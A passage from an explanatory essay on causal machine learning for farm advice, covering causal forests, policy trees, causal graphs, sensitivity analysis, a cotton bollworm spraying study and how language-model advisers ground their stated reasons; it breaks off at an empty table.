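*Personalizing Sustainable Agriculture with Causal Machine Learning* (Giannarakis, Sitokonstantinou and colleagues, 2022) uses the method to examine where an eco-friendly farming programme raises soil carbon. Lithuanian farmers declare each field's crop when they apply for subsidies, and the same records show which fields were in the programme. The researchers counted a field as treated if it used the programme's practices in 2020 and 2021. They adjusted for nine climate variables and let the effect differ between three kinds of land.

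| Land use | Effect on soil carbon (percentage points of topsoil) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perennial pasture | +0.06 | −0.22 to 0.34 |
| Simple pasture | −0.08 | −0.42 to 0.26 |
| Winter wheat | −0.09 | −0.63 to 0.45 |

None of these effects is distinguishable from zero, and the study was unlikely to detect an effect even if there was one. Soil carbon changes slowly, and each field had only one value for the whole period from 2017 to 2021, which began before the treatment. The values were predictions from another model, not laboratory measurements.

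Giannarakis and colleagues presented the work as a proposal, and it won an award as one. They acknowledge the mismatch in dates. But they also coloured a map of individual fields by estimated effect and described the darker fields as better suited to the practices. A farmer could easily mistake the map for advice about their own field, although it is based on three estimates, one for each kind of land, and even the signs of those estimates are uncertain.

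The average gain in the 2025 study of winter wheat rotations is much clearer, with a standard error about a fifth of the estimate. The evidence that warmer and wetter regions gain less is weaker (p = 0.027 for temperature and 0.092 for rainfall, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Clay content and organic farming make no detectable difference. The researchers recommend promoting winter wheat in the east of the country and using cover crops or erosion control in the west.

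They also project that the gains could vanish or reverse under high greenhouse gas emissions. This projection treats the difference between cool and warm districts as the effect of warming a single district. But warm districts may also have different soils and farming practices, and a study that compares places can't fully separate their effects from those of temperature.

Sitokonstantinou (2022), in *Big Earth Data and Machine Learning for Sustainable and Resilient Agriculture*, found no significant average effect of crop rotation on plant productivity, but the estimated effect varied considerably from place to place. Rotation may help in some places and do harm in others. The variation could also be noise, because estimates for many small groups differ even if the true effect is the same everywhere. A map of effects therefore needs a measure of how uncertain the differences are.

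### Causal forests

The simplest form of double machine learning requires the analyst to choose the characteristics by which the effect may vary. A causal forest searches for these characteristics. It consists of decision trees, which divide fields into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions, but it selects the questions differently from an ordinary forest. Suppose each sandy or humus-rich field lies either in a valley or on a hill, with equal numbers of each kind at each nitrogen rate.

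| | Present rate | 40 kg more | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valley, sandy | 9.0 t/ha | 9.5 t/ha | 0.5 |
| Valley, humus-rich | 9.0 t/ha | 9.1 t/ha | 0.1 |
| Hill, sandy | 6.0 t/ha | 6.5 t/ha | 0.5 |
| Hill, humus-rich | 6.0 t/ha | 6.1 t/ha | 0.1 |

A tree built to predict yield first separates the valley from the hill, because their mean yields differ by 3 t/ha, while those of the two soils differ by only 0.2 t/ha. A causal tree first separates the soils, because the effect differs by 0.4 t/ha between them and not at all between the valley and the hill.

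With real data, some apparent differences in effect are due to chance, and a tree that looks for the largest difference will tend to find those. The usual remedy is to let one part of the data choose the questions and another part estimate the effects. The forest repeats this with thousands of trees on random subsets of the data. For a new field x, each past field i gets a weight αᵢ(x) that depends on how often the trees put the two in the same final group. In its simplest form the estimate is

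θ(x) = Σ αᵢ(x) T̃ᵢỸᵢ / Σ αᵢ(x) T̃ᵢ²

This is the slope between residuals from double machine learning, calculated mainly from the fields most like x.

*Modeling and explaining fertilizer effect heterogeneity on maize yield in Ghana* (Kouame, Heuvelink and Bindraban, 2026) lists three assumptions behind the method: there is no unrecorded confounding, every field has some chance of receiving either treatment, and one field's treatment doesn't affect another field's yield. The paper treats all three as satisfied because its data come from randomized trials. Randomization satisfies the first two but doesn't guarantee the third, because rain can wash fertilizer from one plot onto the next.

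### Accurate forecasts and profitable advice

Kakimoto, Mieno and colleagues (2022), in *Codes and Data for Causal Forest Approach for Site-specific Input Management*, tested how well causal forests choose the most profitable nitrogen rate for each part of a field. Such choices rely on data from on-farm trials that vary the rate from plot to plot. Nobody can observe the best rate for a spot in a real field, so Kakimoto and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials from a known yield formula. In every scenario, the causal forest came closer to the true best rates than three methods designed to predict yield (a random forest, a boosted random forest and a neural network).

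They also concluded that a model's accuracy in forecasting yields is almost no guide to how good its recommended rates are. The journal version, *Causal forest approach for site-specific input management via on-farm precision experimentation* (2022), makes the milder claim that accurate yield predictions "need not imply" accurate rates.

Kouame and colleagues got the opposite ranking from real harvests. They used 2,854 maize yields from fertilizer trials in Ghana to compare a causal forest with two boosted random forests. One boosted forest was trained to predict yields, and the other to predict the difference in yield between a fertilized plot and an unfertilized one. The causal forest explained 24 per cent of the variation in the observed differences, and the boosted forests explained 32 and 38 per cent.

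This result is a reason not to assume that a method labelled "causal" will estimate effects more accurately, but the test didn't favour the causal forest, because randomized trials leave no confounding for it to remove and one of the other models was trained on the same kind of difference used for scoring. The researchers paired each control plot with several fertilized ones and split the data at random, so the same plot could appear in both training and testing. They also treated fertilizer as a yes or a no, counting any nitrogen rate of 45 kg per hectare or more as yes, so none of the three models could recommend a rate.

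Wang and Yang (2026), in *Accurate prediction is not profitable advice*, scored nitrogen advice by the profit it loses. They used 892 yield curves from two long-running British experiments, Broadbalk and Woburn, and calculated profit in tonnes of grain per hectare:

profit = Y(N) − b × N / 1000

N is the nitrogen rate, and b is the number of kilograms of grain needed to pay for one kilogram of nitrogen. In the two-field example, b is 6. In Britain it rose from 4.1 in January 2020 to 10.7 in January 2023.

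Wang and Yang illustrate the problem with two made-up predictions of one measured curve. The first is wrong by 1.5 t/ha at every rate but has the right slope, so it recommends exactly the right amount. The second is wrong by only 0.24 t/ha, but it bends too gently and recommends 50 kg too much, which costs 0.11 t/ha in profit. Among the six models they trained, the rank correlation between yield error and lost profit was 0.09. Six models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but there is no sign that more accurate yield forecasts led to better recommendations.

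The benchmark was RB209, the standard British fertiliser guide, which adjusts for soil, previous crop and expected yield but not for prices. At price ratios up to 6, the recommendations from all six models lost more profit than the guide's, and they did better only when nitrogen was unusually expensive. The table gives results for Broadbalk years that were not used to train the models. A large error is a loss of more than 0.3 t/ha.

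| Advice | Median loss (t/ha) | Loss in the worst tenth of cases (t/ha) | Average excess nitrogen (kg/ha) | Large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RB209 | 0.035 | 0.562 | 6 | 42 |
| Machine learning alone | 0.070 | 0.872 | 25 | 62 |
| RB209 with a cautious machine-learning correction | 0.033 | 0.518 | 1 | 37 |

None of the six models was a causal forest or used double machine learning. But the experimenters set the nitrogen rates, so farmers' choices can't have confounded the data. The models did badly because they had learned the level of the curve better than its slope, and a causal method applied to the same few noisy plots might have done badly too. When Wang and Yang refitted a curve without one observation, the best nitrogen rate typically moved by 23 kg.

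The most successful remedy moved each recommendation part of the way towards the average for similar fields, added a constant, and limited the adjustment where the six models disagreed. This reduced the median loss by 24 per cent at Broadbalk and, without retraining, by 43 per cent at Woburn. The Woburn result is the stronger evidence, since the planned significance test at Broadbalk gave p = 0.70. Replacing the models' recommendations entirely with group averages increased the loss by 15 per cent, so some individual detail was still worth keeping.

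The money at stake is usually small. Profit changes little near the best rate, and at a price ratio of 5 an error of 20 kg costs a median of 0.023 t/ha, or less than £5 with grain at £200 per tonne. Duncan and Brorsen (2026), in *Spatial Spline for Variable Rate Nitrogen Using On-Farm Experiment Data*, found something similar for American farms. Across 1,000 simulated fields, their method of varying the rate within a field gained an average of $1.47 per acre over a uniform rate. This was 67 per cent of the possible gain, so even perfect knowledge would have been worth only about $2.20. The gain of 52 and loss of 28 in the two-field example are large by this standard. The stronger reason for field-specific advice is to avoid the rare large errors, which in the table cost about 16 times the median loss.

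### The reason that results

"On fields like yours, another 40 kg of nitrogen adds about half a tonne, which is worth 52 more than it costs." If the estimate is sound, it shows the grower whether to add the nitrogen, which neither a yield forecast nor a SHAP chart does. But it doesn't show why the field responds. The sandy field might respond strongly because rain washes nitrogen out of it or because it contains little humus, and the estimate would be the same. The grower might do better to split the dose over several dates in the first case and to add manure in the second. A grower who has just spread manure for the first time also can't tell whether the estimate still applies.

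A characteristic associated with a larger effect may not cause it. Kouame and colleagues used SHAP to see what their three models' estimates depended on. A drought index mattered most in two models and soil aluminium in the third, although the models' estimates were similar, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.87. The SHAP scores describe how the models make their estimates, but the trials randomized fertilizer and not drought, so they can't show that irrigating a dry field would make its fertilizer work better. The index also describes the growing season, so a farmer buying fertilizer before planting can't know its value yet.

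The causal forest in that study had 5,000 trees, so nobody could read it to see why it gave a particular estimate. One way to get a readable result is to keep the flexible models for the first two steps of double machine learning but make θ(X) a simple formula. The winter wheat study did this with four characteristics, and the formula fits in a small table.

A policy tree simplifies the decision instead of the effect. The analyst allows only a few yes-or-no questions and looks for the tree that earns the most, in this case by maximizing

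Σ π(xᵢ) × [200 × θ(xᵢ) − 48]

where π(xᵢ) is 1 if the tree recommends the extra nitrogen for field i and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose four equally common kinds of field have these net gains per hectare from the extra 40 kg:

| | No manure | Manure |
|---|---|---|
| Sandy | +52 | +12 |
| Humus-rich | +12 | −28 |

Fertilizing every field gains an average of 12 per hectare. A decision tree with the single question "Have you spread manure?" recommends nitrogen only where the answer is no, and gains 16. Adding a second question about soil raises the gain to 19. With the one-question tree, the owner of a manured sandy field can see exactly why the software advised against nitrogen, but loses 12 per hectare by following the advice. Any error in the estimates of θ also carries over to the tree, and its questions may need to change when prices change.

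*Causal machine learning for fertilizer recommendations*, a thesis on smallholder maize in Chiapas, Mexico, also learns a rule for choosing fertilizer directly from farm records. It reports higher profits, but these come from an offline evaluation, which uses past data to estimate what the rule would have earned.

Duncan and Brorsen wanted recommendations that are stable as well as readable, because the machine-learning models now used in American on-farm trials often overfit and give widely varying rates. In their model, yield rises with nitrogen up to a plateau whose height varies smoothly across the field. A grower can at least compare a map of these plateaus with the yields the combine harvester recorded.

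The American corn study *Near-Optimal Nitrogen Recommendations for Precision Agriculture via Sequential Screening and Hierarchical Refinement* uses an even simpler rule. It starts with all 16 nitrogen programmes in the trials and, after each season, drops those that clearly yield less than the best one in the same state. It recommends the remaining programme with the least nitrogen, then refines the choice for each site. The most common recommendation in a state typically suited only a third to a half of the trial blocks, so the site still mattered. The reason for the advice is simply that the trials found no clear gain from using more nitrogen.

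## When a causal explanation is scientifically grounded

A causal explanation such as "on fields like yours, another 40 kg of nitrogen adds half a tonne" is only as scientific as the analysis behind it. Reviewers can check where the causal graph came from, whether it fits the records, and how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn the estimate. They can also compare the estimate with experiments and test whether it holds in places the data don't cover.

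### Explanation and evidence

The philosopher James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that to explain an outcome is to know how it would change if someone intervened on its causes. The relationship doesn't have to hold everywhere. A nitrogen response that holds between 100 and 200 kg per hectare explains yields in that range, even if it doesn't hold at 400. By this standard, the estimate of half a tonne partly explains the harvest, although nobody knows why the field responds. A deeper explanation would answer more what-if questions, such as what would happen if the grower split the dose.

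Woodward's account requires an explanation to answer what-if questions, but the answers also have to be true. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to explain, rather than the model's opacity. Sullivan's example is a model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours were of its own kind. The coins ended up segregated. Anyone can follow every move, but the model only shows how segregation could arise. Explaining segregation in a real city takes evidence that its residents have such preferences and act on them, and researchers gathered some of that evidence only many years later.

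In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) objects that machine-learning models, unlike Schelling's board, are grounded in data about the phenomenon from the start, but don't provide knowledge of the mechanisms behind the patterns they find. This seems the better description of yield forecasts, since the doubt is about why green fields tend to yield more, not whether they do. Sullivan's description fits a hand-drawn causal graph better, because an expert can draw one without any data. On either view, making a model readable doesn't show that its reasons are true.

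How much evidence is enough depends partly on how much harm an error would do. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that higher stakes call for stronger outside validation of a model and more transparency. A small error in a nitrogen rate costs a British wheat grower a few pounds per hectare, whereas a cotton grower wrongly advised not to spray can lose much of the crop.

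### Graphs drawn by experts

Specialists usually draw causal graphs from the literature and their own knowledge, and they seldom show their sources. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 graphs from four leading medical journals. Published evidence for the arrows accompanied 11 of the graphs, another 11 came with only a statement that such evidence existed, and 50 had no justification. In 54 per cent of cases, the researchers who drew the graph adjusted for different variables from those indicated by it. Some left out a confounder, mostly because they had no data on it, and others added variables that were not confounders.

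The choice of variables can reverse a result. *Let's DAG in*, which argues for using causal graphs in behavioural ecology, describes an exercise in which 174 research teams analysed the same two datasets. Their estimates varied so much that some had opposite signs, and one of the main reasons was that the teams used different variables in their models. Drawing causal graphs would have shown what the teams disagreed about, even if it didn't make them agree.

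Experts also disagree about individual arrows in a causal graph. In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026), three annotators judged which of 71 kinds of corporate action directly affect which of 11 items in a company's accounts. This should be easier than judging arrows in ecology, because accounting has written rules and the annotators had a written rubric. They finally labelled 222 pairs as direct, but had agreed unanimously on only 95 of them.

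### Testing a graph against records

Each missing arrow in a graph is a claim that data can contradict. Suppose an expert thinks that rain affects the number of moths in a field only by wetting the soil:

rain → soil moisture → moths

Among fields with equally moist soil, rainfall and moth numbers should then be unrelated. If the relationships are linear, the correlation between rain and moths should equal the product of the correlations along the chain. With 0.8 between rain and moisture and 0.5 between moisture and moths, it should be 0.4. If the records show 0.1, the correlation that remains at a fixed level of moisture is

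(0.1 − 0.8 × 0.5) / √[(1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.5²)] = −0.58

If there are enough fields to rule out chance, the graph is wrong. The obvious fix is to add a direct arrow from rain to moths, since heavy rain can itself reduce moth numbers.

Large graphs imply many such independences, but most follow from a few others. *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (2024) describes a graph that implies 753 of them, of which only 5 need testing. But passing these tests only weakly supports a graph. The reversed chain, in which moths moisten the soil and the soil makes it rain, implies the same independence, so it would pass the same test.

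Failing a test is more informative, although it may not show where the fault lies. In the corporate data, an action that has no direct effect on an item should become unrelated to it once the analyst holds the item's direct causes constant. Jonnalagedda and colleagues found that most of the associations that should have vanished did not. The annotators may have missed some arrows, or an unrecorded factor may connect the variables.

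Experiments test the arrows in a causal graph more directly. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) uses a graph in which extra caffeine has no direct effect on students' grades once their course load is fixed. If an experimenter fixes the course load, varies the caffeine and finds that grades change, the graph is false. Similarly, a farmer can test an estimated nitrogen effect by randomizing the nitrogen rate across strips of similar land and checking whether the strips differ by about as much as estimated.

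### Graphs discovered from data

Causal discovery uses these tests in reverse, to infer a graph from data. The PC algorithm, which *Causal SHAP* uses, starts by joining every pair of variables with a line. It deletes a line if the two variables become unrelated when others are held constant, then adds arrowheads where the pattern of independences allows only one direction. For the chain of rain, soil and moths, it would correctly remove the line between rain and moths but leave the other two lines without arrowheads.

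The algorithm relies on faithfulness, the assumption that statistically unrelated variables are not causally connected. Good farming tends to violate this assumption. A grower who irrigates just enough to make up for missing rain gets much the same yield every year, so irrigation and yield look unrelated and the algorithm deletes the link between them. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, point out that a related assumption, about correlations instead of independences, would work equally well for many algorithms. Neither assumption implies the other and nobody can test either, yet researchers rely on faithfulness mostly by convention. They also argue that benchmarks are not neutral, because whoever designs one decides which assumptions its data will satisfy.

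PC can do reasonably well on simulated data. A common test is ALARM, a model of intensive-care patient monitoring with 37 variables and 46 arrows, according to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026). In *CasualSynth* (2026), PC missed or invented 12 connections in this network with 1,000 samples and 9 with 10,000, so ten times the data removed only a quarter of the errors. Results on a wider range of simulated graphs are worse. In *CausalArena* (2026), PC scored 0.25 to 0.35 on ten kinds of graph, while a baseline that orders the variables at random scored 0.27 to 0.31. GIES, which is designed to use data from interventions, scored 0.42 to 0.61.

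Real records are harder still for discovery methods. Jonnalagedda and colleagues followed 2,901 American companies over 31 quarters. They measured how often a method ranks a pair of an action and an account item that experts labelled "direct" above a pair they did not, where guessing scores 0.5. Among pairs that share an action, discovery methods scored between 0.53 and 0.70, and a simple correlation between the action and later accounts scored 0.82. But 0.82 overstates what the accounts reveal, because ignoring them and only counting how often experts had called an item "direct" for other actions would score 0.86. Among pairs that share an item, which removes this shortcut, correlation scored 0.64 and no discovery method exceeded 0.58. These scores are best cases because the researchers used the expert labels to choose each method's settings.

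Some of the expert labels may be wrong, so the scores don't measure the methods alone. But the researchers also found that 40 of the 71 actions were too rare for even a simple comparison to detect a modest effect reliably. Farm records have the same weakness, with short time series, few interventions and actions that tend to happen together.

*Hierarchical Causal Structure Learning* (Hermes, van Heerwaarden and colleagues, 2025) applied causal discovery to data on Swiss winter wheat, with ten variables and between 305 and 634 plots in each of four years. The method learns the causal arrows among plot-level variables from a single year, so that differences in weather between years can't distort them. In the resulting graph, the protein content of the grain and the number of days until the ears emerge are both direct causes of yield.

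Agronomists have long known that high-yielding wheat tends to have less protein. But yield and protein form in the same grain at the same time, and the variety can influence both. The method assumes that no unrecorded variable differs between plots and affects more than one trait, which is a strong assumption for a wheat trial. Hermes and colleagues simulated the yields that would result from setting grain protein to 1.4 and 19.2 per cent, the lowest and highest values in the data. Ordinary wheat has about 10 to 15 per cent, so 1.4 may well be a recording error. It is also unclear how a farmer would carry out the intervention. Sowing another variety and withholding nitrogen would both change the protein, but they would affect yield very differently.

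Experts know that some causal links are false, such as moths causing rain, so causal graphs drawn by experts are a better starting point for advice than graphs learned from data. Data are more useful for finding faults in expert graphs than for replacing them.

### How strong a confounder would have to be

No test of independence can rule out every hidden confounder. *Lost without a cause*, a commentary for health researchers, recommends sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the result. The simplest version finds the tipping point at which the estimated effect disappears.

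For a linear regression with one hidden confounder, the arithmetic is

estimated effect = true effect + γ × δ

Here γ is the confounder's effect on the outcome, and δ is how much more common the confounder is among treated cases than among untreated ones with the same recorded characteristics. The regression in the Greek sowing study estimated an effect of 546 kg of cotton per hectare, with a 95 per cent interval that had a lower bound of 211. Careful farming was the most important hidden variable in that study, and the table shows how much more common it would have to be on the treated fields.

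| Extra yield from careful farming | Gap that cancels the estimate of 546 | Gap that cancels the lower limit of 211 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 kg/ha | impossible (over 100 points) | 42 percentage points |
| 1,000 kg/ha | 55 percentage points | 21 percentage points |
| 2,000 kg/ha | 27 percentage points | 11 percentage points |

The last column is approximate, because recording the confounder would also change the width of the interval. If careful farming adds 1,000 kg, only an extreme imbalance would explain the whole gain, but a moderate one would leave the data compatible with no gain. Someone who knows the cooperative can judge whether a gap of 21 points is likely, which is easier than judging the study's own test, because that test averaged over simulated confounders of many strengths.

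Analysts often compare the tipping point with the strength of a variable they recorded. In the corporate data, a hidden confounder would have to be 11 times as strong as company size to explain the associations that the expert graph couldn't account for. The multiple means little if company size is a weak confounder. For a wheat field, a multiple of three would be reassuring if the comparison were with soil type, but not if it were with field shape.

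### The cotton bollworm

The graph that Tsoumas and colleagues drew for the cotton bollworm is well documented by the standard of the medical journals. They cite research for most of its arrows, such as the finding that the insect completes its life cycle only between 17.5 and 32.5°C. The graph includes the Southern Oscillation Index, a measure of air pressure across the Pacific, because it correlates with the size of the first spring generation in Australia. It is unclear whether the index matters in Greece, which is an example of link uncertainty within a single arrow.

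Specialists' choices also changed over time. The graph in *Causality and Explainability for Trustworthy Integrated Pest Management* (Tsoumas, Sitokonstantinou and colleagues, 2023) had variables for migration and season. The 2025 graph has neither, and it adds the wind at the time of spraying.

The data came from pheromone traps that Corteva had placed across the cotton-growing areas of mainland Greece. Agronomists counted the trapped insects every three to five days. From 2019 to 2022 this produced 398 trap sequences and 8,202 data points, along with records of spraying and crop damage. The researchers planned to add satellite measurements, soil maps and weather forecasts.

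One part of the framework forecasts whether the pest will be present at the next count. It uses an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each input:

score = constant + f₁(temperature) + f₂(humidity) + f₃(soil moisture) + …

A user can see exactly how much each input raised or lowered the score, so SHAP is not needed to approximate it. This explains the model completely, but the curves still come from correlations. If moist fields have more moths because they lie near a river, the soil-moisture curve will include the river's effect.

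The framework then computes what-if explanations for this predictor, and the researchers describe these as recommended interventions. But the predictor's inputs are satellite measurements and weather forecasts, and a farmer can change few of them. Spraying, the most obvious action, is not among the inputs as the article defines them. The calculation also doesn't use the causal graph, so the advice a farmer receives from this "causal and explainable" framework could involve no causal step.

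Most of the framework was still a plan. Tsoumas and colleagues first presented it in a workshop's proposals track, and they end their 2025 article by saying they intend to implement it. The article does estimate one causal effect, that of spraying.

### Did the spraying work?

The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in sprayed fields with the change in unsprayed fields over the same period. Permanent differences between fields cancel out, and so does anything that affects all fields alike in a given week. The equation is

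Yᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁ × treatedᵢₜ + αᵢ + γₜ + εᵢₜ

where Yᵢₜ is the accumulated catch in field i by week t, αᵢ is a constant for each field, γₜ is a constant for each week, and β₁ is the effect of spraying. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without spraying the catches in both groups would have grown by the same amount. None of the other variables in the causal graph appears in the equation.

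| Year | Fields with traps | Sprayed fields | Estimated effect on accumulated catch | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 82 | 18 | +35.6 | 30.6 to 40.6 |
| 2020 | 81 | 7 | +37.0 | 29.8 to 44.2 |
| 2021 | 109 | 12 | −13.9 | −20.8 to −6.9 |
| 2022 | 126 | 23 | −8.6 | −13.5 to −3.6 |

Spraying appears to have increased the pest population in the first two years and reduced it in the next two, and all four estimates are statistically significant. Insecticides can increase a pest population by killing the pest's natural enemies, but that would hardly explain why the estimated effect reversed in 2021.

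Tsoumas and colleagues think the main problem may be that farmers sprayed at the wrong time or in the wrong way, in fields that already had more pests. Those higher starting numbers can make spraying appear to increase pests even when it reduces them. In an invented example, traps in one field catch 10 moths a week until the farmer sprays after week 3, which cuts the catch to 6. Traps in an unsprayed field nearby catch 4 a week throughout.

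| Accumulated catch | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infested field, sprayed after week 3 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 36 | 42 | 48 |
| The same field without spraying | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Unsprayed field nearby | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |

The average total in the sprayed field rises from 20 before spraying to 42 afterwards, an increase of 22. In the unsprayed field it rises from 8 to 20, an increase of 12. The method therefore estimates that spraying added 10 moths, when it lowered the average by 8, from the 50 expected without spraying to 42. An accumulated count can only rise, and it rises faster where there are more pests, so the two fields' trends would not have been parallel even without spraying. Weekly catches would have given an estimate with the right sign here, but they too would be misleading if the pest was multiplying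 faster in the sprayed field.

The causal graph doesn't help with this problem because it has only one variable for the pest population, with spraying among its causes. Farmers also spray because they have found pests, but a graph without loops can't have arrows in both directions between two variables. The usual solution is to use a separate population variable for each week, so that this week's moths influence the decision to spray and spraying influences next week's moths.

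The researchers also suspect that some fields recorded as unsprayed had been sprayed. Corteva trusts its records of treated fields but is less sure of the rest, because farmers may not have reported using competitors' cheaper products, or may have belonged to environmental schemes that forbid pesticides. Such errors would normally make a real reduction look smaller. They could make it look like an increase only if the unreported treatments worked better than the reported ones. Tsoumas and colleagues add that the trends may not have been parallel for other reasons, or that a hidden confounder may have changed during the season.

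The intervals are probably too narrow as well. Successive totals from the same trap are far from independent, and the estimate for 2020 is based on seven sprayed fields. Jonnalagedda and colleagues cite earlier research in which tests on this kind of data found significant effects for made-up interventions far too often.

These explanations are plausible, but the same problems could have affected 2021 and 2022. The reductions in those years look right because everyone expects insecticide to kill insects, and the analysis gives no other reason to prefer them. If the question had been about crop rotation, where neither an increase nor a reduction would surprise anyone, a reversal caused by bias could easily have been mistaken for a difference between seasons.

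The researchers propose asking experts, or a recommendation system, which times and places were suitable for spraying, so that they can separate the effect of the pesticide from the effect of bad timing. They also plan to train a classifier to identify fields that were very probably unsprayed, and to test for parallel trends.

### Success in new places

Another part of the framework is meant to forecast pest numbers in places and crops unlike those in the training data. If most records come from cotton fields, an ordinary model may learn to associate cotton with bollworms and then fail in maize. Invariant learning looks for relationships that stay the same across environments, which here are climate zones or host crops. Invariant causal prediction tests each possible set of inputs to see whether the outcome depends on it in the same way in every environment. It keeps only the inputs that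 appear in every set that passes. Invariant risk minimization instead trains a model to build features for which the same prediction rule works best in each environment.

Both rest on the idea that causal mechanisms are stable while mere correlations shift. They also assume that the environment affects the pest only through the recorded inputs. If northern bollworms have more natural enemies and nobody records them, the assumption fails and possibly no set of inputs passes. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) warns that tests of this kind give the result "nothing is causal" when the data fit a causal graph only approximately, and farm data fit one approximately at best.

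Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested whether using only causal inputs makes models more accurate in new settings. They used 16 tasks from health, education, employment and other areas. For each task, they sorted the inputs by whether they cause the outcome, trained models on different sets of inputs, and tested them on a new group of people or institutions. In all 16, models that used every input were more accurate in the new setting than models that used only the causal ones. Adding effects of the outcome to the causal inputs also helped. High blood pressure, for example, is partly a consequence of diabetes, but it helps predict diabetes in new populations. Invariant risk minimization did no better than ordinary models trained on causal inputs.

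This doesn't contradict the theory, which is that causal inputs protect against the worst possible shift. Ordinary shifts may be much milder. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the supposedly causal inputs had themselves changed their relationship to the outcome, so the tests show that the theory's assumptions failed and don't refute the theory. That is fair, but the theory is little help to a developer who can't tell beforehand whether its assumptions hold. In one favourable example, from *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023), a model with causal constraints predicted worse on familiar data but better when the correlations among the inputs changed.

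The right test of a causal explanation is whether an action's estimated effect in one region matches what happens when farmers take that action in another. Accurate forecasts in a new region don't test this. A model can forecast bollworms well in Thessaly and Macedonia from the greenness of the fields without showing that spraying would help.

### What becomes a variable

In May 2026 Sitokonstantinou, a co-author of the bollworm study, raised a problem that none of these checks addresses. Before anyone can draw a causal arrow, someone has to choose variables to represent the farm. One example is recording the adoption of advice as yes or no. The bollworm equation similarly records spraying as 0 or 1, regardless of the product, dose or weather.

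A related problem is that researchers who study crop rotation or diversification often lack field records, so they infer practices from satellite vegetation indices. They can then estimate effects only for practices visible from space. Satellite images can distinguish maize from wheat but won't show that a farmer halved a pesticide dose. The measured outcome may also be a proxy. Caterpillars eat the cotton, but pheromone traps catch male moths, some of which may have flown in from elsewhere.

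Institutions also influence which questions researchers ask. Research programmes concentrate on politically or economically important crops and regions, and smallholders and minor crops are underrepresented. The bollworm data fit this pattern because a company that sells pesticides collected them on a major export crop.

Sitokonstantinou says that such choices "are not mistakes", because they reflect real limits of data and governance, and asks modellers to make them explicit. Disclosing them can make a reason more accurate, though it won't recover the practices that satellites miss. For example, "Rotation raises productivity here" might become the much narrower claim that "fields where satellites detected a change of crop were greener the next year".

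### Trials, crop models and farm records

A randomized field trial gives the best evidence that an action changes the harvest. In Woodward's terms, researchers answer a what-if question by carrying out the intervention. But they can answer such questions only for the rates, soils and seasons in the trial, and the results may not show how the effect comes about. Trial staff may also apply treatments more carefully than a busy farmer would.

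Process-based crop models offer a different kind of reason, calculating growth, soil water and nitrogen day by day from equations that represent plant and soil processes. An agronomist can simulate the same season with and without an extra 40 kg of nitrogen and see how much of it ends up in the grain, the straw or the drainage water. Simulations can answer many more what-if questions than a trial can, including some about future weather. But if a modeller adjusts the equations to match past yields, the model may produce the right yield only because two errors cancel, and its explanation of that yield would then be wrong. Many crop models also leave out pests, weeds and shared machinery.

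Unlike the other two, causal machine learning can use records from thousands of ordinary farms, including their mistakes and compromises, and estimate how an effect varies among them. But it has the weakest protection against confounding, so a farmer should usually trust a trial on similar land over an estimate from such records.

The three are more useful together. For example, the sandy field's strong response to nitrogen could come from rain washing nitrogen away or from a lack of humus, and farm records alone may not show which. A crop model can calculate what each cause would imply. If rain is the cause, splitting the same dose over several dates should raise yields most in wet springs, and a trial that randomizes split and single doses can test that. A grower who is then told to split the dose because rain is washing nitrogen out of the soil gets an explanation that the trial could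 have disproved.

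## Causal reasons written by language models

A language model can tell a grower to split the nitrogen dose because rain is washing nitrogen out of the soil, whether or not anyone has tested this in a trial. These models learn from text that includes a great deal of agronomy, so the reason will usually sound right. The amount of evidence supporting it depends on how the developer built the system.

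In some systems, other software produces an estimate and the language model only puts it into words. *Generative AI for Agriculture (GAIA)-Phase II First Year Report* (Hoogenboom, Joshi and Pavan, 2025) describes a prototype for smallholders that works this way with DSSAT, a widely used crop model. A language model turns the farmer's question into a simulated experiment, such as a comparison of several fertilizer rates. DSSAT runs the experiment with local soil and weather data, and a language model summarizes the results in plain English. In other systems, the language model receives facts about the farm and writes both the advice and the reason.

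The prototype first decides whether a question needs a simulation. If it doesn't, the language model answers from earlier runs or from the literature. Two answers in the same conversation can therefore have very different support, and a farmer may not know whether an answer came from a new simulation, an earlier run or the literature.

Companies describe the basis of their advice only in general terms. According to AgNavigator's *OneSoil takes aim at farm data overload with ‘AI Agronomist’*, the Swiss company OneSoil combines language models with satellite data and its own models of field boundaries, crops and productivity zones. Its agronomists helped shape the prompts. Satellite data can show that part of a field is growing poorly, but not what extra nitrogen would do there. Syngenta's launch announcement for Cropwise AI, which Precision Farming Dealer carried, lists weather history, more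 than 80,000 observations of crop growth stages, and yields from research and on-farm trials. Trials could support causal advice, but Syngenta does not say in the announcement whether any particular reason is based on one.

### Two texts about one field

On the sandy wheat field from the earlier example, another 40 kg of nitrogen per hectare adds an estimated 0.5 tonnes of grain. The grain is worth 100 and the nitrogen costs 48. Here are two invented texts that a grower might receive.

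| Written from the estimate | Written without an estimate |
|---|---|
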